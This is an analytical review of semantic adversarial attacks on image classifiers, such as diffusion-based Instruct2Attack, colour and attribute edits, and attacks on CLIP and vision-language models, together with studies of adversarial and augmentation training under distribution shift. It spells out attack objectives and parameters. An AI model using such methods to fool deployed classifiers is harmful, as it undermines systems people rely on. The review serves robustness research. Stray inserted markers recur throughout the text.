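The first semantic attacks changed colours. In 2018, Hossein Hosseini and Radha Poovendran shifted the hue and saturation of whole pictures without changing the brightness. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes this and several later attacks. One from 2020 recoloured only regions that look natural in many colours, such as a background wall. The same year, Anand Bhattad and colleagues gave a colourisation network misleading hints about which colours to use, and also altered the textures of objects.

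Attacks on nameable attributes began with faces. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues used generators with a separate setting for each attribute, such as age or eyeglasses, and adjusted the settings by gradient descent until a gender classifier made a mistake. Optimising age alone lowered the classifier's accuracy to 35%, compared with 96% for the worst of ten random settings. Optimising age, chubbiness and pale skin together lowered it to 1%, compared with 81% for random settings.

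More attributes generally made the attack stronger, but the generator mattered too. With a different generator and five attributes, optimisation reduced the classifier's accuracy to 70.4%, while ten random tries reduced it to 32.8%. The optimisation evidently missed errors that random tries found easily.

Diffusion models removed the need for a fixed list of attributes. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) converted a photograph into noise, then adjusted the noise or the diffusion model until the regenerated picture fooled the classifier. With access to a face-recognition network, they succeeded on 99% to 100% of 500 pictures. However, the attacker doesn't specify what should change, so nobody can say in advance whether the attack will add snow, darkness or something else.

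### How Instruct2Attack works

Instruct2Attack makes adversarial edits to a picture by following a written instruction. Liu and colleagues built it on InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion editor that compresses a picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 32 × 32 × 4 numbers. Each edit takes 20 denoising steps.

At each step, the editor estimates the noise three times: without the photograph or the instruction (e₀), with the photograph only (e₁), and with both (e₂). An ordinary edit combines the estimates like this:

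e = e₀ + 1.5 · (e₁ − e₀) + 7.5 · (e₂ − e₁).

The first difference is the image guidance, which pulls the result towards the original photograph. The second is the text guidance, which pulls it towards the instruction. The attack multiplies each by an array of weights, α and β:

e = e₀ + 1.5 · α · (e₁ − e₀) + 7.5 · β · (e₂ − e₁).

Each array has the same shape as the code, so the attacker controls 2 × 32 × 32 × 4 = 8,192 numbers. The multiplication is entry by entry, so the attacker can weaken the guidance in one part of the picture without changing it elsewhere. Every weight must lie between 0 and 1. The search starts with all of them at 1, which gives the ordinary edit.

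The attack also limits how far the edited picture may depart from the original. The limit uses LPIPS, a measure that passes both pictures through a neural network (here AlexNet) and computes the distance between their internal features. Liu and colleagues set the maximum at 0.3, because ordinary edits have an average distance of 0.29. For an edited picture x′ of a photograph x with correct label y, the attacker tries to maximise

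classification loss(x′, y) − 100 · max(0, LPIPS(x′, x) − 0.3).

The search runs up to 200 steps of projected gradient descent and stops early if the picture fools the classifier while staying within the distance limit. If the finished picture is still too far from the original, a final correction changes the overall image and text strengths, which are normally 1.5 and 7.5. It sets the text strength to zero, raises the image strength until the picture is within the limit, and then raises the text strength as far as the limit allows.

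### Ordinary snow and adversarial snow

The most informative experiment used 500 ImageNet photographs, the instruction "make it in snow" and six classifiers without any special defence. Liu and colleagues compared the ordinary edit with attacks that optimised one array of weights or both. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Original | Ordinary snow | Text weights optimised | Image weights optimised | Both optimised |
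| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 69.6 | 64.0 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.2 | 81.0 | 50.0 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.0 | 81.4 | 51.6 | 35.4 | 13.4 |
| Swin-B | 81.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 10.0 |
| Swin-L | 82.4 | 82.4 | 54.2 | 36.0 | 8.8 |

ResNet-50 had a net loss of 29 correct answers out of 500 in ordinary snow, and adversarial optimisation caused a further loss of 348. Swin-L, a large transformer, had no net loss in ordinary snow, but adversarial snow lowered its accuracy by 73.6 points. Average-case accuracy in this editor's snow is therefore almost useless for predicting worst-case accuracy.

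Liu and colleagues also attacked 5,000 photographs with five instructions each. Four were the same for every picture: "make it at night", "make it in snow", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". The language model GPT-4 generated the fifth from an automatic caption, choosing an edit that suited the picture, such as adding bamboo behind a panda. Accuracy averaged over the five instructions was 2.11% for ResNet-50 and 8.40% for Swin-L.

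The most quoted result is for an adversarially trained Swin-L, then the top model on a public ranking of robust ImageNet classifiers. Its accuracy was 78.92% on unaltered photographs, 59.56% under AutoAttack (a standard set of pixel attacks, here with a budget of 4/255), and 4.98% under Instruct2Attack. The model was trained only against small pixel changes, so its training offered no guarantee against changes as large as those made by Instruct2Attack.

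### Is snow the weakness?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers fail because scenes with snow or darkness are relatively rare in the training data. If that were the main cause, ordinary snow should also do considerable harm, but in their experiment it lowered the six classifiers' accuracy by only about three points on average.

The choice of instruction also made little difference. Swin-L scored 8.94% with adversarial snow, 9.84% with night, 6.34% with sketches and 6.04% with vintage photographs. In the tests on renditions and generated images, ordinary sketches were much harder for classifiers than ordinary snow. A vintage photograph is a fairly mild change, yet it was slightly more effective for the attacker than the other instructions over all the classifiers and defences tested. The differences would probably be larger if each attack mainly exploited the condition named in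 its instruction.

The weights themselves are another reason for doubt. Since no weight can exceed 1, changing β can only reduce the pull towards snow at particular places. Changing α loosens the editor's grip on the original photograph, and this did more damage than changing β for every classifier in the table. For Swin-L, optimising α alone lowered accuracy by 46 points and optimising β alone by 28. (Weaker image guidance may leave more room for the instruction, and the final correction can raise the overall text strength, so an adversarial picture could still contain more snow than the ordinary one.)

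The attack also works with small edits. With an LPIPS limit of 0.1 instead of 0.3, ResNet-18's accuracy was still only 15.6%. Its accuracy was 64.0% on ordinary snowy pictures, whose average distance from the originals was 0.29. A picture within 0.1 of the original probably can't contain much snow, although nobody measured this.

The 0.3 limit is loose enough to permit very damaging changes that have nothing to do with weather. Liu and colleagues also ran an attack that adds optimised noise under the same limit, with no instruction. It reduced the accuracy of all six undefended classifiers to 0.04% or less, so it was more effective than Instruct2Attack.

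One result suggests, however, that the placement of snow could matter a good deal. When the attacker optimises only the text weights, the image guidance stays at full strength, and the attack changes only where and how strongly the editor follows the instruction. This is the closest the experiment comes to rearranging the snow, and it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.6% to 30.4%. But changing 4,096 separate weights could also turn the text guidance into a pattern that no longer looks like snow.

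DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to clean it before classification. It works less well against the adversarial edits than against pixel noise. In a test using 200 pictures, the snow instruction and attacks designed to overcome DiffPure, a defended Swin-B scored 68.5% against pixel noise, 62.5% against noise with the LPIPS limit and 20.5% against Instruct2Attack. The edits are probably coarser than noise, or at least more like what a diffusion model would produce in a photograph. Since a diffusion model made them, it isn't very surprising that another one fails to remove them.

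The edits transfer only partly between classifiers. If the snow itself caused the errors, a snowy picture optimised against one classifier should be about as hard for the others. Averaged over the five instructions, the six undefended classifiers scored 80% on the originals, 6.5% on edits optimised against themselves, and 57.15% on edits optimised against another network. Less than a third of the accuracy loss therefore carried over. That loss of about 23 points is still much larger than the three points lost to ordinary snow, which suggests either that the classifiers partly share a weakness or that the edited pictures are harder in general.

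Edits transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers, which averaged 39.90% accuracy on edits made against another such network. Liu and colleagues also highlight an attack made against Swin-L that left ResNet-18 with 17.42% accuracy, which they describe as a success rate of 82.58%. That rate overstates the attack's effect, because ResNet-18 misclassifies 30% of the original photographs, and its adversarially trained version misclassifies 47%.

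On balance, the results show that these classifiers are vulnerable to structured changes that a diffusion editor can make while following an instruction, but they don't show that the snow itself makes the changes harmful. Liu and colleagues don't report two controls that would be useful. One is to run the same attack with an instruction that asks for no change. If that did nearly as well, snow would be mostly incidental. The other is to set the weights at random, to see how much damage comes from uneven guidance alone.

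The result is broadly consistent with the earlier illustration of how an attacker benefits from thousands of settings, but the illustration's formula doesn't apply directly because it assumed normally distributed settings. These weights start at the top of a fixed range and can only decrease.

### Why ordinary snow did so little harm

ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points on ordinary snow edits here, but about 15 on weather edits in Mofayezi and Medghalchi's benchmark. The strength of the edits may explain part of the difference. In *CNS-Bench*, where strength is adjustable, ResNet-50 lost 2 points at a low setting and 19 at the highest. Liu and colleagues used the editor's default strengths and didn't count how many of the ordinary edits had clearly visible snow, so some edits may hardly have changed the photograph.

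The editors also work differently. InstructPix2Pix uses the original photograph at every step, so it may preserve the object better than Mofayezi and Medghalchi's editor, which regenerates the picture from a new description. Mofayezi and Medghalchi's weather edits also include fog, which could account for some of the gap because it hides detail across the whole picture.

Filtering can't explain the difference between these two experiments, because neither removed failed edits. But it does affect comparisons with *CNS-Bench* and ImageNet\*, whose makers filtered their pictures. With a filter, the measured drop in accuracy from Instruct2Attack's ordinary snow might have been even smaller than 5.8 points. No experiment has varied the editor, the strength and the filter separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

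A stronger ordinary edit would narrow the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy, but probably not close it. If ordinary snow had lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 20 points instead of 5.8, the model would still have scored above 57%, compared with 2.0% under attack.

### Do the pictures keep their labels?

Fazlija and colleagues count an edit as adversarial only if the original photograph has exactly one correct label and the classifier predicts it. After the edit, people must still choose that label more often than any other, while the classifier must predict a different one.

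Liu and colleagues report no check of this kind, even though they instructed GPT-4 to propose edits that would leave the object's category unchanged. A check is necessary because, for example, GPT-4 proposed adding a teddy bear to a photograph of a baby's crib. ImageNet has a teddy bear class, so a classifier that answered "teddy bear" would correctly name an object in the picture, but the test would count the answer as an error.

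Edits may change the correct answer more often for scenes than for objects. Liu and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of pictures in 365 scene categories, and lowered one ResNet-50's accuracy from 53.70% to 0.61%. Places365 has a separate class for snowfields, so adding snow to a picture of a field may make "snowfield" the correct answer.

The LPIPS limit provides some reassurance, but LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures' features in a network, and a small part of a picture can determine its label. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 automatic measures of the difference between two pictures with people's judgments of whether a picture had been modified. Even the best measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with those judgments.

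Diffusion attacks have visibly damaged pictures before. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph of a woman sitting in a sled with a man standing beside her. An attack called ACA removed the woman from the picture. The label might still be correct if it were "sled", but not if it described the woman.

For *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three paid workers labelled each of 2,400 pictures made by adversarially changing an image generator's style settings, and the majority answer was correct for 98.7% of the pictures. This is good evidence that people can still recognise what pictures made by that attack show, but the pictures covered only 12 broad categories, mostly kinds of scene. Telling apart ImageNet's 120 dog breeds in heavy snow would be much harder.

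In a larger study, Fazlija and colleagues instead asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half were real photographs, and the other half came from one of six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three attacks changed colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's, Bhattad and colleagues', and Natural Color Fool (2022). The other three used diffusion models: DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA.

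| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average rating, altered pictures | Average rating, real pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Recolouring from hints | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible if the two average ratings differed by at most 0.2; the smallest difference was 1.1. AdvPP's pictures looked the most real but seldom fooled the classifier, while the attack that nearly always succeeded produced the least realistic ones. Six attacks are too few to establish a general trade-off, but an attack's success rate is a poor guide to how natural its pictures look.

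Failing this test is less serious for an attack that adds snow, because the snow is supposed to be visible. An obviously edited picture of a dog is acceptable as long as people would still call it a dog, but neither this study nor the one by Liu and colleagues measured whether they would. Raters could still recognise most objects behind the optimised snowflakes of the earlier attack, but this may not hold for a different editor.

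The 2.0% for ResNet-50 is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy only if every edited picture still matched its label. If some edits destroyed the object, the true figure could be higher, though only a very large number of invalid pictures would bring it near 71.6%. The exact gap is uncertain.

### Pictures generated from text alone

Later attacks also do without the original photograph. The attacker starts with only a phrase, such as "a dog sitting on the floor", and generates a picture that fits the phrase but fools a classifier. The label is even harder to verify in this case because it can't be carried over from an original photograph. *AdvDiff* (2023), an early attack of this type, acknowledges that such pictures have no corresponding ground truth.

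Hu, Wang and colleagues try to deal with this problem in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (NeurIPS 2025). They identify three ways in which an instruction is uncertain: many different pictures fit the same words, the words leave out much of the scene, and it is often unclear when a picture stops fitting them.

The variety of possible pictures makes the search harder. Early in the generating process, the picture is mostly noise, so a classifier's response to it is a poor guide to the final result. Calculating how every change will affect the finished picture takes a lot of computation. The optimiser may also end up making the generator draw the wrong thing instead of making the classifier mislabel the right one. This concern applies to Instruct2Attack too, because it optimises its weights through the whole editing process.

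As a compromise, Hu and colleagues take up to four large steps ahead to get a rough sketch of the finished picture, then attack the sketch. They also limit how far the picture can drift from one generated without an attack. When pictures were optimised against a ViT, looking ahead raised the attack's average success rate over six classifiers from 43.3% to 60.1%.

To compensate for missing details, they weakened the text guidance near the edges of the picture to let the background vary more. Under a tight limit, this raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3%. They also extended the method to three-dimensional objects. After they changed the lighting, materials and camera, ResNet-50's accuracy on the adversarial objects rose only from 7.7% to 20.0%, so the effect didn't depend on one exact view. However, ordinary objects from the same generator were also hard to classify, with an accuracy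 of 21.5% in the main test.

Under ImageNet's usual scoring, an attack on a picture of a great white shark succeeds if the classifier answers "tiger shark". Hu and colleagues therefore also tested broader categories, counting only answers outside the correct category as successes. For pictures optimised against ResNet-50, the average success rate was 62.0% with the original labels and 47.9% with the broader ones. For ConvNeXt, the rates were 75.8% and 57.4%. The two tests also used different prompts and sets of categories, but the visible changes were almost the same size, so confusion between similar classes probably accounts for much of the difference.

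Their other safeguard is to generate a harmless twin of each adversarial picture. The success rate covers only pairs in which the classifier recognises the twin:

relative success rate = pairs with a recognised twin and a misclassified adversarial picture ÷ pairs with a recognised twin.

The twins are very similar to the adversarial pictures, with an average LPIPS distance of about 0.03 to 0.05, so if a twin shows a canoe, the adversarial picture very likely does too. This is more convincing than a limit of 0.3, but it still relies on a classifier to recognise the twin and an automatic measure to compare the two pictures.

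Some of the resulting changes resemble natural shifts that nobody asked for. Hu and colleagues point to a castle that acquired fog and a jellyfish whose lighting changed. Zhu and colleagues found that a search over prompts favoured the word "foggy". These examples are better evidence than Instruct2Attack's snow that adversarial and natural changes can look alike, because the instruction for the snow image specified the weather. But a few selected pictures can't show how often an unrestricted search produces fog.

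Vision-language models are also vulnerable, though less so in this test. Hu and colleagues optimised pictures of four kinds of vehicle to fool a small version of CLIP, then asked other models to choose the vehicle from a list. The relative success rate was 97.5% for the CLIP model under attack, 35.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

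### Keeping the edit to the named condition

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) addresses the worry that an optimised edit changes more than the named condition. It concerns software that constructs road maps while a vehicle is driving. Without further restrictions, the attack could warp the sky or alter the fronts of nearby buildings, which no weather would do.

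The attack uses CLIP to keep its edits close to a condition described in text. It subtracts CLIP's embedding of the original picture from that of the edited one, and rewards changes that point in the same direction as the text's embedding. It also penalises unwanted changes. Restricting the edits this way didn't make the attack less effective, and in some settings made it more so. Damaging edits can therefore stay closer to a named condition, at least for this task and as measured by CLIP.

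An optimiser can exploit CLIP's errors, so an image can meet a CLIP-based restriction without satisfying a person. Hu and colleagues raise a similar objection to using CLIP to judge whether an adversarial picture matches its text. A stricter test of Instruct2Attack would combine such a restriction with human judgments of the object and the weather.

Standard evaluations don't yet measure whether people still agree with the original label. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, catalogue 18 diffusion-based attacks on image classifiers and use five criteria for comparing attacks: success rate, transfer to other models, number of queries, fluency of any text, and ability to evade defences.

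## Whether training against one kind of failure helps with the other

Adversarial training against small pixel changes did little to stop Instruct2Attack, which left an adversarially trained Swin-L with 4.98% accuracy. That shows poor transfer from one attack to another, but transfer to ordinary snow or real paintings might be different. Researchers have tested for transfer in both directions by changing how a network learns and then testing it on a kind of failure that its training didn't cover. The results depend a good deal on how the images change, and differ even between fog and snow.

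### Pixel training and unaltered pictures

Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training clearly helped on video. In the basic test, a classifier labels one frame of a clip. The harder test adds the frames just before and after it, up to 20 in all, which look nearly identical to a person. The clip counts as correct only if the classifier labels every frame correctly. The frames are unaltered, but the scoring is worst-case, as if an attacker could choose which one the classifier sees.

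On two collections of clips, the adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points, meaning they did better on the worst frames than their accuracy on the first frames predicted. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes to many pixels. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s, by 8.5 points on one collection and 0.7 on the other.

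The training makes a network's predictions steadier from frame to frame, but an ordinary ResNet-50 is still a better choice than one trained this way.

Robustness to pixel attacks did not come with robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but the result on the renditions in ImageNet-R was much better. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its base model. This is only one network, and its extra layers, which smooth its internal signals, may explain part of the gain. Adversarial training could still have helped, because renditions lack much of the fine detail in photographs, and a network that has learned to ignore faint pixel patterns may depend less on that detail.

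### Stronger training against pixel changes

The first version of ImageNet-UA, by Kang and colleagues, shows how the strength of adversarial training affects robustness to other attacks. They trained 48 networks against eight types of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their main score covers six attacks that were not part of the pixel-trained networks' training: optimised snow, optimised fog, warping, changes to JPEG compression, a wavy pattern called Gabor noise, and pixel changes with a limit on the sum of their sizes.

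For each attack, they tested a network at six strengths and computed

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies that direct training achieved).

"Direct training" means adversarial training against that same attack. If a directly trained network averages 70% over the six strengths and the tested network averages 35%, the score is 50. The score measures how much of the robustness achievable through direct training a network gets without training on that attack.

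The table compares training with the two common pixel budgets. The per-value budget limits the largest change to any value, in units of 1/255, and the overall budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Score, per-value pixel attack | Mean score, six unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-value budget 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
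| Per-value budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-value budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-value budget 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Overall budget 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| Overall budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Overall budget 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Pixel training with a small per-value budget of 4 triples the score on unseen attacks and lowers ordinary accuracy by less than three points. With larger budgets, the network keeps improving against the per-value attack until about 16, but it gets worse against the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that it has specialised in the attack used in training. The drop in ordinary accuracy can't fully explain the decline, because the network with the largest overall budget has even lower ordinary accuracy and still scores 50.5.

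Training on both kinds of pixel attack together raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice as much computation. So even the best training on pixel attacks achieves about half of what direct training would.

Training with an overall budget substantially improved the scores for every unseen attack except fog, an exception that the average doesn't show. Optimised snow consists of many small local changes, which may be why training on pixel changes helps with it. Fog reduces contrast over large areas, and Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network also did much worse than an ordinary one in ordinary fog. Whether pixel training helps evidently depends more on how a change alters the picture than on whether the change is a type of weather.

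### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Adversarial training could hurt performance under natural shift, for example by making a network rely more on an object's surroundings. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) derived this effect in a linear model in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, then looked for it in real networks.

Their model predicts a number from several input features, each multiplied by a weight. Core features determine the answer. Spurious features don't, but they correlate with the core ones in the training data, as a snowy background might correlate with huskies. An attacker who can change the inputs within a budget ε can always add the same amount to the size of the error, so the loss under attack is

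(|ordinary error| + ε · N)².

N measures the size of the weights. For an overall budget, N is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a per-value budget, N is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose one core and one spurious feature are almost perfect copies of each other in training. A model could give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5, and make nearly the same predictions. Against an overall budget, N is 1 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. Splitting the weight makes the attacker 29% less effective, so adversarial training encourages the model to use the spurious feature. If that feature stops matching the core one in new data, the model makes larger errors.

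Against a per-value budget, N is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight gains nothing. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, the classifier can rely on it alone with a weight of one third, which cuts the attacker's effect to a third. Moayeri and colleagues therefore predicted that training with an overall budget would generally increase reliance on spurious features, and that training with a per-value budget would do so only if those features were large in scale.

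They tested 20 adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad categories and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The networks were ResNets of two sizes, each trained with both kinds of budget at five strengths. In one version of the test, the background comes from another picture of the same category, and in the other, from a random picture. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a network depends on a suitable background. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with an overall budget, but for only five of the ten trained with a per-value budget. For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest overall budget, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its initial value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

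A test with land birds and water birds gave similar results. In training, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background. When the backgrounds no longer matched, all ten overall-budget networks and six of the ten per-value networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did.

Moayeri and colleagues also found that the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet. They attribute the difference to ObjectNet's unusual backgrounds. That seems plausible but isn't certain, partly because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects. Comparing ratios is also a problem because weaker classifiers usually keep a smaller share of their accuracy. If a shift halves the ratio of right to wrong answers, a network with 80% accuracy keeps 83% of that accuracy, while a network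 with 60% accuracy keeps only 71%. Adversarially trained networks have lower ordinary accuracy, so some of their extra loss would occur anyway.

The same objection applies to the background tests, but probably not to the noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues. They added noise either to the object or to the rest of the picture and compared the damage, adjusting for each network's general sensitivity to noise. Stronger adversarial training made networks relatively less sensitive to the object on both datasets when the budget limited the total change to the image, but on only one when it limited the change to each pixel value.

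In a further experiment, they gave small photographs a slight red or green tint that partly indicated the class. Networks trained on pictures whose tint indicated the class more reliably were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures were tinted in the same way. Relying on a cue that could fail elsewhere can therefore make a classifier harder to attack, which casts some doubt on the idea that one general weakness explains both kinds of failure.

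### When adversarial changes reduce reliance on the wrong cue

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that the trade-off is not universal. Their model has two classes and two features, one core and one spurious. Each feature forms two clusters, and its separability m is the squared distance from the midpoint to a cluster's centre, measured in standard deviations. If a linear classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight τ, its accuracy is

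Φ((m₁ ± τ·m₂) / √(m₁ + τ²·m₂)),

where m₁ belongs to the core feature and m₂ to the spurious one. The plus sign applies to examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minus sign to the exceptions.

The formula shows why training rewards using a spurious cue. Suppose both separabilities are 4 and the cue agrees with the label in 95% of training examples. A classifier that ignores the cue is 97.7% accurate whether or not the cue agrees with the label. With τ = 0.5, accuracy is 99.6% when the cue agrees and 81.4% when it doesn't. Using the cue this way raises accuracy on the training distribution to 98.7%, but lowers it to 90.5% on a test where the cue agrees with the label only half the time.

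Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean data, used it to make adversarial changes to that data, and then trained a second classifier on the changed data. This is simpler to analyse than adversarial training, which generates new attacks at every step. When the spurious correlation was moderate, changes with a per-value budget made the second classifier more robust to the shift for a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one.

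This may be because the attack moves both features towards the wrong class by the same amount. If the core clusters start 3 units from the midpoint and the spurious clusters start 2, a shift of 1 unit leaves them at 2 and 1, so the core feature becomes relatively more useful. If the spurious clusters start farther out than the core ones, the spurious feature becomes relatively more useful. The attack also makes the spurious feature more misleading in the exceptional examples, which can lead the classifier to rely on it less if there are enough of these examples to affect training.

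These results come from artificial data, although Wang and colleagues got the same patterns when they used standard adversarial training on it. These patterns help explain why Moayeri and colleagues found such mixed results for per-value budgets. For snow, they imply that the effect of pixel training could depend on how often the training photographs show a class in snow, and on whether the snow is easier to recognise than the object.

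### Attacks on shifted pictures

A network that resists pixel attacks on clear photographs may not resist them on snowy ones. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, by attacking them on images with natural shifts and on images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. They also tested the networks on ordinary images, using six attacks that the networks had not been trained against.

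On ImageNet, accuracy under pixel attack was on average 27 points lower for shifted pictures than for ordinary ones. Unfamiliar attacks lowered accuracy by 22 points. For most shifts, a straight line predicted a network's accuracy under attack on shifted pictures from its accuracy under attack on ordinary ones. Fog was again an exception, because the line fitted less well and its slope on ImageNet was only about 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on ordinary pictures brought roughly 1 point in fog.

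Li and colleagues extended the trend lines to estimate the best that current methods could achieve. By this estimate, a network with 100% accuracy under attack on ordinary ImageNet pictures would reach only 43% on the shifted ones. This is a long extrapolation because no existing network is close to 100%, and the results on ImageNet-A show that such trends do not always stay linear. In the conference version, Li et al. (2024) report checking the prediction and confirming that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift.

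Robustness to pixel attacks also predicted robustness to some other attacks much better than others. Among the ImageNet networks, it accounted for 95% of the variation in robustness to an attack that changes colours, 52% for one that warps the picture, and 1% for one kind of noise attack limited by LPIPS. Instruct2Attack also limits its edits with LPIPS, which makes its success against a network near the top of a pixel-attack ranking less surprising.

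### Varied training pictures against attacks

In the other direction, the most useful tests involve AugMix and style-transfer training, since researchers have tried both on ordinary edits and on optimised weather. The table combines ResNet-50 accuracies on Mofayezi and Medghalchi's edited photographs with Kang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scores for optimised snow and fog. These scores have the same meaning as in the earlier table.

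| Training | Ordinary photographs (%) | Drawing edits (%) | Weather edits (%) | Optimised snow (score) | Optimised fog (score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 40.0 | 58.1 | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| With style transfer | 71.5 | 43.6 | 60.1 | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| With AugMix | 75.6 | 48.0 | 62.4 | 24.7 | 28.6 |

Style-transfer training and AugMix both help with ordinary edits. Style-transfer training raises accuracy by 3.6 points on drawings but lowers it by 1.8 on ordinary photographs. AugMix raises accuracy by 8 points on drawings and 4.3 on weather. Some of AugMix's gain is probably due to a better classifier overall, since accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose by 2.3 points. Differences of a point or two may also be due to chance.

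Style-transfer training makes almost no difference against optimised weather, even though it was meant to reduce reliance on texture. AugMix roughly doubles the score for optimised snow and nearly doubles it for optimised fog, although it uses neither noise nor adversarial examples. The reason is unclear, but the result is direct evidence that training on randomly varied images can help against some optimised changes.

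The improvement is still small. A score of 24.7 means the AugMix network achieved about a quarter of the accuracy that direct training would. The test is also fairly lenient, because it includes mild attacks and requires the attacker to aim for a randomly chosen wrong class. In the expanded version of ImageNet-UA, AugMix and DeepAugment together gave almost no protection.

Results for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 show the same problem more starkly. Li and colleagues included two networks trained to withstand corruptions in their comparison. The better one was 96.6% accurate on ordinary pictures and 1.0% accurate under pixel attack. On shifted pictures it was 83.5% accurate, more than any adversarially trained network in the comparison. An adversarially trained network near the top of the ranking was 93.3% accurate on ordinary pictures, 76.0% under shift and 70.8% under attack.

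The flat-boundary model gives one reason to expect this. Suppose that training cuts the error rate under random changes tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. The distance to the nearest error then grows only from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations, so an attacker needs a change about a third larger.

### Training on the worst snow

Model-based robust training tries to combine the two approaches. Robey and colleagues keep the min-max goal of adversarial training but replace the pixel budget with a range of weather or lighting. In the notation T(x, s) for picture x with settings s, the goal is to find the weights w that solve

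min over w of the average, over training pictures, of [max over s in S of loss(f(T(x, s)), y)].

Each training step searches for the snowfall that makes the current network do worst on a picture, then adjusts the weights to handle that snowfall.

Nobody can write down a formula for T that adds realistic snow, so Robey and colleagues train a second network to add it. They need one collection of clear pictures and one of snowy pictures, but no labels or matching pairs of the same scene. Their usual method, MUNIT, learns to separate a picture's content from its conditions. It can then redraw the content of a clear picture under different conditions, while other networks check whether the results look like the snowy pictures. Eight numbers, each between 0 and 1, set the conditions. Robey and colleagues used this approach for snow, fog and brightness on ImageNet, and for traffic signs and house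 numbers.

They then tried three ways to choose the settings during training:

- Model-based data augmentation adds pictures with random settings.
- Model-based robust training draws several random settings and keeps the most harmful ones.
- Model-based adversarial training changes the settings step by step in the direction that increases the loss.

The second method is closer to random augmentation than it sounds. The published pseudocode gives every picture in a batch its own random snowfall, repeats this k times, and keeps the whole set with the largest total loss. Hard and easy snowfalls largely cancel out within a batch. If the loss on each of 64 pictures varied independently and normally from one snowfall to the next, keeping the worst of ten sets would raise the average loss by only about 0.2 standard deviations, whereas choosing the worst of ten snowfalls separately for each picture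 would raise it by about 1.5.

Robey and colleagues' methods improved accuracy by up to 30 points over other training methods on parts of ImageNet-C, including snow, frost, brightness and contrast. On the smaller datasets, the gains over the best existing classifiers reached 20 to 30 points. They could also combine two learned conditions to prepare a network for both at once, and reuse a condition learned from one dataset to train a classifier on another.

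These are the largest gains in this direction, but they are best cases. The method needs examples of the condition in advance, which gives it an advantage over ordinary training and pixel training. If those examples come from the same simulator as the test, training prepares the network for that simulator's snow in particular. A gain over networks trained without snow doesn't show that the snow's difficulty matters, since random learned snow also adds examples of the condition.

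*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) discusses the method under distribution shift, separately from attacks that perturb pixels. This seems right, because the main experiments measure accuracy on shifted pictures, not on pictures whose snow an attacker has optimised to fool the trained network. An attacker who could adjust only the eight numbers that control the learned snow would probably find fewer errors after this training, but Instruct2Attack adjusts 8,192 numbers and can make changes that the learned snow doesn't cover.

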